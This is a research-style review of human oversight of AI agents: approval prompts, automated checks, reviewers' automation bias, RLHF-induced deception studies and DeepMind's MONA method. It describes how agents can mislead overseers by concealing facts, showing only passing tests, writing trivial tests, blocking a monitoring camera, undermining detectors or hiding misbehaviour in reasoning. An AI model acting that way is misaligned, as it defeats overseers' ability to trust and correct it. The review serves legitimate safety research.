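Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116 instead of six.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Habit or fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers missed about 83% early on. Showing people fewer prompts might therefore only bring them back to blocking about 17%. They probably also need prompts that describe what a command will do, and some reason to expect that it could be harmful.

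Anthropic studied its own product and published the results as it made the check the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. That probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to a company's live database, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the check stopped harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the check blocks a command in about one session in ten.

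Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

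### Letting the agent run and stepping in

As people get used to Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

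Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users are good at spotting danger. About a third of interruptions are to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons is specifically to prevent harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns.

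Interrupting an agent can only prevent harm that takes a while to happen. A user who watches an agent spend 20 minutes building the wrong feature has time to stop it, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts. A person can prevent an irreversible action like that only by refusing it beforehand. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public developer interface are irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million.

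People are also less involved when the work is more complex. In the same sample, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says this is partly because approving every step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

### Good plans and flawed plans

Users reject 39% of plans, so they probably read plans more carefully than they read prompts. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of how often people detect harm, because they may reject a plan for using a programming library they dislike or for doing more than they wanted. The agent then writes another plan, which could contain the same harmful step as the last one.

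No published study appears to have measured how often people catch bad plans. Researchers would have to plant harmful plans among ordinary ones and count how many people rejected them for the right reason. Recent experiments on approval have tested individual actions rather than plans. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) collected 960 such decisions from 80 volunteers, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through 18 actions in a simulated day.

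The closest evidence is about plans that were flawed by accident. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task, three good and three flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

Only 3% to 27% of participants judged the flawed plans correctly, depending on the task and on how much control they had, compared with 75% to 97% for the good plans. About half the participants couldn't edit the plans, so they judged exactly what the agent had written. In a simple average of their results, they trusted good and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time.

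The study counted any plan below the top grade as untrustworthy, so trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. Without human involvement, the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time despite its imperfect plan. In a clearer case, a customer wanted one transaction to buy euros and another to sell dollars, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so one transaction wouldn't happen unless someone changed the plan. The tutorial had explained this rule, but 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. Of those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% ended up with a correct result.

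Editing also made the good plans worse on average. When participants edited the plan for setting an alarm and the agent then carried it out alone, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 95% when nobody edited the plan. Participants who edited plans reported more mental effort and frustration. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

An agent can fail even when its plan is good. He and colleagues found that the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan had the highest grade. In a task to arrange a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error nobody could have caught by reading the plan. The result was right in 22% or 23% of cases when participants approved each action, and in 3% to 6% when they left the agent to carry out the plan.

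The agent in this study is much less capable than today's agents, which make fewer mistakes of this kind. It also wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and a plan written to mislead would presumably be harder to catch. But the experiment shows that people who can read and edit a plan can still miss what is wrong with it.

### Why reviewers side with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A reviewer who knows an agent is usually right is vulnerable to both.

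Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well 192 people judge a chatbot's answers. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered first alone and again after questioning a chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. The chatbot's initial answer was right on three of the four questions. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have got 75% by always agreeing with its initial answer.

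Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot initially got wrong, though in 20 of those 72 cases the chatbot itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Their overall score of 71% implies that they also gave the wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 questions it had initially got right, so their scepticism lost them more correct answers than it gained.

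Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better. An approval screen could similarly show the best case against a plan beside the plan.

Reviewers had much more time in a second experiment. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each (around 16 hours per person). Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check. The freelancers with suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%, while GPT-4 was right on 75%. After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

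So time doesn't help much if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to check an answer, but it may help more if they have it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden fault. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of theirs and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

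In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved fault, reviewers still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Seeing the agent fail made them more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers are less likely to catch a mistake when the agent has been working reliably.

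Earlier research also suggests that reviewers add less as the machine gets better. Recchia and colleagues describe a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An older review, by Lyell and Coiera, found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to keep in mind, as they do when prompts interrupt other work.

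European law already addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but a later law postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

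An ordinary coding agent probably doesn't count as high-risk. Even where the duty applies, knowing about the bias may not be enough to overcome it, since participants in both of Recchia's experiments knew the AI was sometimes wrong.

### When review is worth the time

A person with an hour a day for approvals can give 18 seconds to each of 200 prompts, or 12 minutes to each of five plans. This is a strong reason to ask people for only a few decisions, even though nobody has measured how well they detect harmful plans. Those decisions should be the ones where a mistake would be serious or permanent.

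*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes systems that judge the risk of each action and involve a person only when it is high. The survey found no such system in commercial use in May 2026. Anthropic's automated check comes fairly close, because it lets most actions through and returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The person then sees fewer prompts, and a larger share of them deserve attention. It is not yet known whether people become more alert as a result.

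Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it found that testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice is consistent with that finding if people are much more careful when they sit down to examine one important change than when they answer a prompt in the middle of other work. This is plausible, but the experiment covered only prompts that came up during other work.

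A reviewer can judge "Delete 4,000 customer records that have no backup" much more easily than the command that would do it. A plan written this plainly can show the purpose of the work and its riskiest steps, but not what the agent will decide along the way. It would make sense for reviewers to approve the plan once, then approve each irreversible action when the agent reaches it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. If that rate is typical, a task with 100 actions would produce about one extra prompt.

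The reviewer also needs enough time and a way to check the plan that doesn't depend on the agent. A database engineer may need only ten minutes to review a plan to move a database, but someone who has to look up every term may spend 20 minutes on research and only become more convinced by a wrong plan. An organisation could test its reviewers by occasionally slipping a harmful plan in among the real ones and seeing whether anyone stops it.

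## Can an agent trained to win approval learn to deceive?

The forum post *How to solve deception and still fail* describes a tempting view that AI safety will go well as long as people give AI systems detailed feedback, get honest accounts of what the systems' plans will lead to, and make the final decision on whether those plans go ahead. The post gives the usual objection that training an AI for human approval, even indirectly, normally teaches it to deceive people, because deception wins approval more reliably.

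An agent trained to win approval can learn to deceive only if three conditions hold. Some bad work must be able to fool the overseer. Training must reward the approval the agent receives, whether or not the work deserves it. And the agent must find the behaviour that fools the overseer, either by reasoning about the overseer or by trying things and keeping what scores well. The party planner whose plans only look excellent meets all three conditions.

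Suppose an agent does good work 60% of the time, and its overseer approves all of the good work and 30% of the bad. The overseer then approves 72% of the work. If training raises the share of good work to 70%, approval rises to 79%. If training instead makes the work more persuasive but no better, so that the overseer approves 65% of the bad work, approval rises to 86%. Training that rewards approval will favour the persuasive version. The agent doesn't have to want to mislead the overseer, since training reinforces whatever raises approval.

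### Flattery, error, concealment and intent

People use the word "deception" for several behaviours that call for different evidence. Suppose an AI agent drafts a plan for a baker to open a second shop, and she has to approve it before the agent signs a lease. She has mentioned that she likes a site beside the station. The agent is flattering her if it praises the site because she likes it. It makes a persuasive error if it overestimates the passing trade and argues so well that she believes the estimate. It is concealing information if it has found out that the council will dig up the street for a year and leaves this out of the plan. The concealment is intentional deception if the agent leaves out the roadworks because she would otherwise reject the plan.

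Flattery is the easiest to test for. A researcher can tell the agent that the baker dislikes the site, change nothing else, and see whether the praise disappears. To measure persuasive error, researchers need to know the right answers and count how often reviewers accept wrong ones. If that count rises after training, the training has made the errors more convincing, though the agent may believe them too. To establish concealment, researchers must show that the agent had the information and that the reviewer would have decided differently with it.

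Showing that deception is intentional also requires evidence that the agent withholds a fact because of the effect that disclosing it would have. One sign would be that the agent mentions the roadworks whenever they make no difference to the decision and omits them only when mentioning them would get the plan rejected. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, point out that philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Some reject the traditional definition, causing someone to believe what is false, because it also covers honest mistakes.

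The baker loses the same money in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better data on passing trade will fix an honest mistake, while an agent that hides something on purpose may find a way around the next check.

### Supervising an agent that knows more

An overseer who is smarter than the agent can still have trouble judging its work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that the agent, while choosing its action, may consider things the overseer never thinks of, and calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents.

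In its first example, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid and should earn a high reward only if its numbers fit some complete solution. The agent finds a complete solution and enters part of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match the agent's numbers, so it can't tell whether those numbers are right.

The Sudoku agent could settle the matter by showing its whole solution. An agent can't do the same in another of the entry's examples, where the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. The overseer can't tell which pictures contain messages, so it has to reward them all equally. An agent could prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but it has no short way to prove that a picture contains none. A commenter on the entry adds that realistic cases have arguments on both sides, and asks how to get the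 agent to produce the arguments against its own proposal.

Rewarding an agent for explaining its actions may not be enough to make it candid. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers a proposal to reward an agent for the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the baker would rate the lease 0.9 if she didn't know about the roadworks and 0.2 if she did, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 0.5. The agent then gets 0.9 if it stays silent but only 0.7 if it explains fully. A bonus of 0.8 would make explaining the better choice, but it would also give the agent a reason to choose actions that lend themselves to informative explanations.

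Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano in an online discussion whether informed oversight was a real problem. Dai wanted to know why an overseer who can't see why an action is good shouldn't just give it a low rating. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent can't give up all of these actions and stay competitive. He also doubted that anyone could accept only actions they understand, since every action has some consequences that people understand and many that they don't.

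Dai then proposed that overseers ask themselves how much they would approve of the idea if they had thought of it. They would sometimes be wrong, but Dai suggested that they would make the same mistakes if they made the decisions themselves. Christiano disagreed, arguing that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves understand why it works, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. Training an agent is a search of that kind, and the agent may pick up patterns that the overseer can't extract, even with access to the same data.

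Christiano gave the example of an AI that protects its owner from attack and earns a reward whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI looks for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened, such as undermining the owner's means of detection.

In Dai's counterexample, which involves no AI, a person with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries several defences. One happens to mislead the detector, and the person keeps using it because the alarms have stopped, without intending to deceive anyone. If the network is attacked ten times a month and the detector detects eight of the attacks, a defence that stops half the attacks will cut the alarms to four, while one that breaks the detector will cut them to zero and let all ten attacks through.

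Dai meant this as an objection, since people seem to run the same risk without AI. Christiano had already conceded part of the point. Overseers sometimes approve an action only because similar actions have turned out well, and he thought they couldn't compete without doing so. But when they do, the danger can appear even if they rate an approval-directed agent without hindsight.

The agent may also influence what the overseer sees. AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) covers research on "deceptive inflation", which can arise when evaluators observe only part of what happened. For example, an agent that runs 20 tests on its code and shows only the 17 that passed will look better than it is, even though every result it shows is true.

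### Wrong answers that win more approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading when nobody intends it to. The study used two models with 7 billion parameters each, small even for the time. One answered two-choice questions about a long story and argued for its answer, while the other wrote programs to solve set problems.

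The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate ways, once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Reviewers in a pilot study tended to write two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

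Then 35 freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The freelancers could consult the story, but the stories averaged 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,800 words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before and after |
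|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In programming, approval and the reviewers' error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed level, nearly all of the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. On the questions with the task-specific reward, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, worse than a coin toss. Again assuming level correctness, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right ones fell by about 5, so the training had also made it harder for reviewers to recognise a good answer.

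The trained question-answering model selected or invented evidence for its answers and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that could pass the reviewers' own tests even when it was partly wrong. It also made fewer of the common mistakes people usually check for.

### The story the model never read

Wen and colleagues presented this as something that standard training does naturally. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the work and found a problem in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that the information needed to answer the question was missing.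 The reward models were given none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

The model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. That left a persuasive argument as the only way to earn a higher reward.

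They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When they took the full stories away again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. (Even then, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.)

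This seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF misleads people by default. But Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers, so nobody knows how often the corrected model would have fooled people. The programming result has held up better. The software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

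Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies without the computing power of the leading laboratories also shorten their inputs. They added that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long text. One reader objected that their paper had described its set-up as natural, and that later papers had cited it on that understanding.

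The experiment is weak evidence about typical RLHF, but it illustrates the three conditions fairly well. Something similar could happen by accident under advance approval. If an agent lacks the facts it needs, and its approver sees only the plan and the agent's reasons for it, training on the approver's verdicts will mostly improve the reasons.

### Praise that users liked

Chandna and colleagues say the general danger has already appeared in production systems, and they attribute it to training on feedback from users rather than from paid annotators.

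The best-known case of a model flattering users followed an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users and their ideas so freely that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited flattery.

The approval in this case was presumably sincere. Many people like to hear that their idea is good, and they rate the answer before they find out whether it is. An overseer who approves plans is in the same position. But the episode shows only flattery, with no sign that the model held back facts or understood how it was affecting users' judgement.

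### The seller and the missing garage

Abdulhai and colleagues looked for something closer to concealment in conversations between two language models, one of which has private facts while the other trusts what it is told. In one of their four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house whose true features are listed in the seller's instructions. After each of the seller's replies, another model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature.

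Their measure, belief misalignment, is the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth. Suppose the house has no garage, but the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. The seller says that parking has never been a problem, and the buyer's estimate rises to 80%. The error has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, but a count of false statements could miss this because the seller may not have said anything false. Another existing measure, which adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, would give the seller the same score for moving the buyer 30 points towards the truth. Belief misalignment also matched people's judgements of what counts as deceptive better than the existing measures did.

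Across eight models, about 26% of replies were deceptive even when the instructions seemed harmless. Models trained with RLHF deceived at an average rate of 43%, so RLHF doesn't remove deception. We would need to compare the same models before and after training to know whether RLHF causes it. The average could also include tasks on which RLHF made models more honest.

Unlike the question-answering model that had read a tenth of the story, the seller has the facts in front of it, so it is unlikely to be misleading the buyer out of ignorance. Its instructions to get the buyer to the showing also give it an obvious motive. A human estate agent with the same instructions might well keep quiet about the garage. The study is therefore better evidence of what models will do to reach a goal somebody gives them than of any aim they acquired in training. The buyer and the judge are also both language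 models, and people may be harder or easier to mislead.

### From a learned trick to a lasting aim

An agent with a lasting aim to deceive would also deceive in unrelated tasks, and would continue when deception no longer raised its reward. Neither experiment tested for that, but Wen and colleagues did examine their models with a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had detected almost perfectly when another model, which researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, was writing them. On Wen and colleagues' own models, it did no better than chance.

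The probe may have missed a deliberate lie, or the question-answering task may not have involved one, because a model that had read only a tenth of the story usually couldn't know whether its answer was right. The model's habit of arguing convincingly for whichever answer it gives is enough to produce those results.

Some evidence suggests that cheating learned in one setting can spread to others. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that had learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments then misbehaved in unrelated ways. The paper, based on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports some of the same effect outside a company's production training. Misbehaviour that spreads to new tasks is more worrying than a trick that works on one reviewer,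 but it is still far from an agent keeping up a deception for months in pursuit of a goal.

In Dai's discussion with Christiano, another participant imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious goal and also look good to the overseer, then submits the best of them with an innocent explanation. Dai replied that an agent that cared slightly more about looking good and slightly less about the malicious goal would win more approval, so continued training should move the agent in that direction until the malice was gone. The other participant agreed in theory, but said that RL isn't guaranteed to find the highest-scoring agent.

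Dai's argument works when malice lowers the agent's approval during training. It fails for an agent that behaves perfectly until training is over, because that agent loses no approval by waiting, so training does nothing to remove its malice. Even where the argument works, the resulting agent cares only about looking good, so it would exploit a broken detector.

### Judgement that nobody can manipulate

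Christiano's approval-directed agents are supposed to avoid this problem because they do what the overseer would favour after careful thought. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* summarises the intuition that such agents wouldn't lie to their overseers, because their overseers wouldn't want them to. An agent that acts on this hypothetical verdict gains nothing by putting the actual overseer in a good mood, since that doesn't change what the overseer would conclude on reflection. The post acknowledges that this sounds much simpler than it is, and expresses doubt about the training methods Christiano proposed.

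The argument is a sound answer to manipulation, but a weaker one to mistakes that the overseer makes without the agent's influence, which were the subject of Yudkowsky's objection. An agent has to learn about considered judgement from examples, and most of the available examples are ratings that people gave in a few minutes. They would become a better guide only if someone reviewed some of the plans with more time and better information, and corrected the ratings.

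In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice collects doubts about whether such agents differ from ordinary reward-seekers at all. One doubt is that an agent that maximises approval still chooses whatever scores highest, so the usual problems of reward-seeking may return. Requiring approval for the agent's internal steps as well would help, if overseers can read those steps.

### The price of deceiving

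Deception can also be riskier or harder than honest work. Cold Takes' appendices to *Without specific countermeasures* consider an imaginary AI, Alex, that could tamper with its own rewards. If its developers found out later, they might take the reward back or start a large retraining project. Opportunities to tamper might also be rare, and earning reward in normal ways might be easier. According to the appendices, though, the normal ways would probably involve a lot of manipulation too.

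Whether the drawbacks of deceiving deter an agent depends on how hard it is to succeed honestly. A coding agent that can fix a bug in ten minutes has little reason to fake the fix. If the task is impossible, faking is the only way to win approval, and recent models often cheat on impossible tasks. Wen's model was in much the same position because the stories were shortened.

Some kinds of deception also take less effort than others. An agent has to work to forge test results, but not to leave a sentence out of a plan. Limiting how far ahead the agent can scheme doesn't change that. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, accepts in an interview with AXRP (2025) that an agent can still have an incentive to seek undeserved approval within a single step.

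A penalty can deter deception even when deceiving is easy. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a method that works even if the overseer rarely catches a forbidden action, because the penalty grows as the chance of detection shrinks. If undeserved approval is worth 1 point and the overseer detects 1% of cases, an agent that deceives loses points on average when the penalty is above 100 points.

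The overseer needs some chance of detecting every kind of forbidden action, and a fair estimate of that chance. A harmful plan that no reviewer would recognise has an expected penalty of zero, however large the penalty for being caught. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 100 points, an honest agent that is wrongly penalised once in 1,000 actions loses an average of 0.1 points per action, which might teach it to avoid useful work that looks suspicious. An agent that learns only from experience also has a 37% chance of deceiving its overseer 100 times before its first penalty.

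### What a better overseer can close off

Improving the overseer addresses the first of the three conditions. In the earlier example, the overseer approved 30% of bad work, and persuasion could push that to 65%. Suppose a more careful overseer approves only 5% of bad work, and persuasion can push that no higher than 10%. An agent that does good work 60% of the time could then raise its approval from 62% to 64% by becoming more persuasive, but raising its share of good work to 70% would bring approval to 71.5%. Training would then favour better work, even though the agent could still occasionally fool the overseer.

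Both experiments partly support this. Accuracy rose to 72% once the question-answering model and its reward model could read the whole story. Abdulhai and colleagues trained models with a reward that penalised deception, which reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. So this kind of training can remove much deception as well as teach it. But their judge knew the true features of the house. An overseer who doesn't know about the missing garage can't penalise a seller for hiding it, and may reward the sellers who hide it best.

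Reading the agent's reasoning might give the overseer the information they lack. However, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning can hide misbehaviour without ending it. Facts the overseer gets independently of the agent are safer to rely on. If the baker asks the council about roadworks before she approves the lease, she doesn't have to work out whether the agent is flattering her, mistaken or lying. But this protects her only from problems she thinks to ask about, and a more capable agent will know of more problems that she has never heard of.

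## Can approval be arranged so that deception does not pay?

A baker who calls the council before approving a lease can protect herself from one lie, but she can't check every claim in every plan. Several research groups have instead tried to change how approval works so that an agent gains nothing by deceiving its overseer.

The most fully worked-out method is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, which Google DeepMind published in January 2025. It deals with cheating that takes more than one step. Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program, which is scored by how many of the tests it passes. The agent can write trivial tests and then a poor program that passes them all. *MONA* calls this multi-step reward hacking, because the high reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would have earned it alone. A flattering answer is single-step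 reward hacking, since one action earns the undeserved reward.

### Rewarding a step for its promise

In ordinary RL, the agent learns to choose each action so as to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action the agent takes, and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for taking it. The terms in brackets are the rewards for all later steps in the task. E is their expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the whole bracket with a forecast:

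rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The immediate reward, rᴵ, is what the step earns immediately. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training counts only the current step's reward and approval, but the approval itself is non-myopic because the overseer considers later steps when giving it.

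Suppose thorough tests score 0.9, and the program the agent then writes scores 0.6 because the tests are hard to pass. Trivial tests score 0.8 because the overseer finds them a little odd, but the program then scores 1.0. With γ at 1, ordinary RL uses the totals, 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.8 for trivial ones, so it trains the agent to write trivial tests. MONA uses only the scores for the tests themselves, 0.9 and 0.8, so it trains the agent to write thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that trivial tests are the first step in cheating, as long as it rates them slightly lower.

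The example also shows an advantage of approving plans in advance. An overseer who rates a step before seeing the results can't reward it for a success that turns out to be fake.

The DeepMind researchers state the point as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it. By Theorem 3.1, an ordinary RL agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every situation and reward from that step to the end of the task. A MONA agent has one only over the situation its action immediately produces, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. The proof uses the fact that an incentive to control something exists only if a causal chain leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of action. Under MONA, later rewards don't count, so no such chain runs through later situations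 or rewards.

The theorem still leaves a MONA agent with an incentive to control the approval, because it can gain by making a step look better than it is.

The method also depends on the overseer preferring the honest step, if only slightly. Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, what would happen if trivial tests scored as well as thorough ones. Lindner answered that training would favor neither, and the model would follow its existing habits. He thought the experiment had worked mainly because the AI model that scored the tests gave comprehensive ones slightly higher scores, though its instructions mentioned only correctness and validity. He considered this realistic, since a person would also find it odd if every test were the same. That seems fair when the preparation for deception is clumsy. But if the trivial tests in the example had scored 0.95, MONA would have taught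 the agent to write them.

### Three experiments

The researchers ran the test-writing task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now far behind the best. The model first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, and another copy of it scored them. The original copy then wrote a program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score, which made the cheat more rewarding under ordinary RL than in the invented example. To leave room for improvement, the researchers also told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer.

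They trained the model ten times with each method, using the same scores. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests that it never saw. With MONA, the programs earned lower rewards but did better on the separate tests. The model tried out the cheat under both methods, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

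In another task, Gemini made decisions on invented loan applications. The version trained with ordinary RL learned to use forbidden information without being detected, and the version trained with MONA did not.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and score twice. An honest game of 8 steps would earn 0.92, and a dishonest one of 25 steps would earn 1.75. The MONA agent didn't learn to block the camera, because doing so looks pointless to an agent that considers only the next step and the overseer's forecast.

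Because the grid is simple, the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimised and how accurate the forecasts were. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the forecasts were noisy, agents that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon did the task well without cheating. The forecasts came from a program that could already play honestly, so the noise was random, whereas a real overseer's mistakes would more often be biased in one direction.

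### When the overseer waits for results

Using actual outcomes to improve the forecasts can reintroduce the faulty reward. The researchers tried this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task after the agent's first step, then using the result as the approval for that step. The agent soon went back to using forbidden information. It could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still steer the frozen copy towards decisions that scored well, and it received approval when this worked.

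The researchers describe a range of ways to decide approval. The strictest asks whether a step would help the overseer finish the task personally. In their main experiments, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. An overseer could also hand the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. These might predict later consequences better, but traders might notice that a step will lead to a high score by illegitimate means, and bet on the high score without mentioning the means. A still less strict method bases approval on simulations of the whole task. The least strict uses the task's actual result, which makes MONA ordinary RL.

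They expected safety to fall as approval came to depend more on results, and left others to find out how quickly. Heath (2026) began to investigate this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In DeepMind's previously released results for a neural-network version of the game, an agent trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time. A MONA agent with exact forecasts never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. One small model estimated the probability that an action belonged to honest play, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two.

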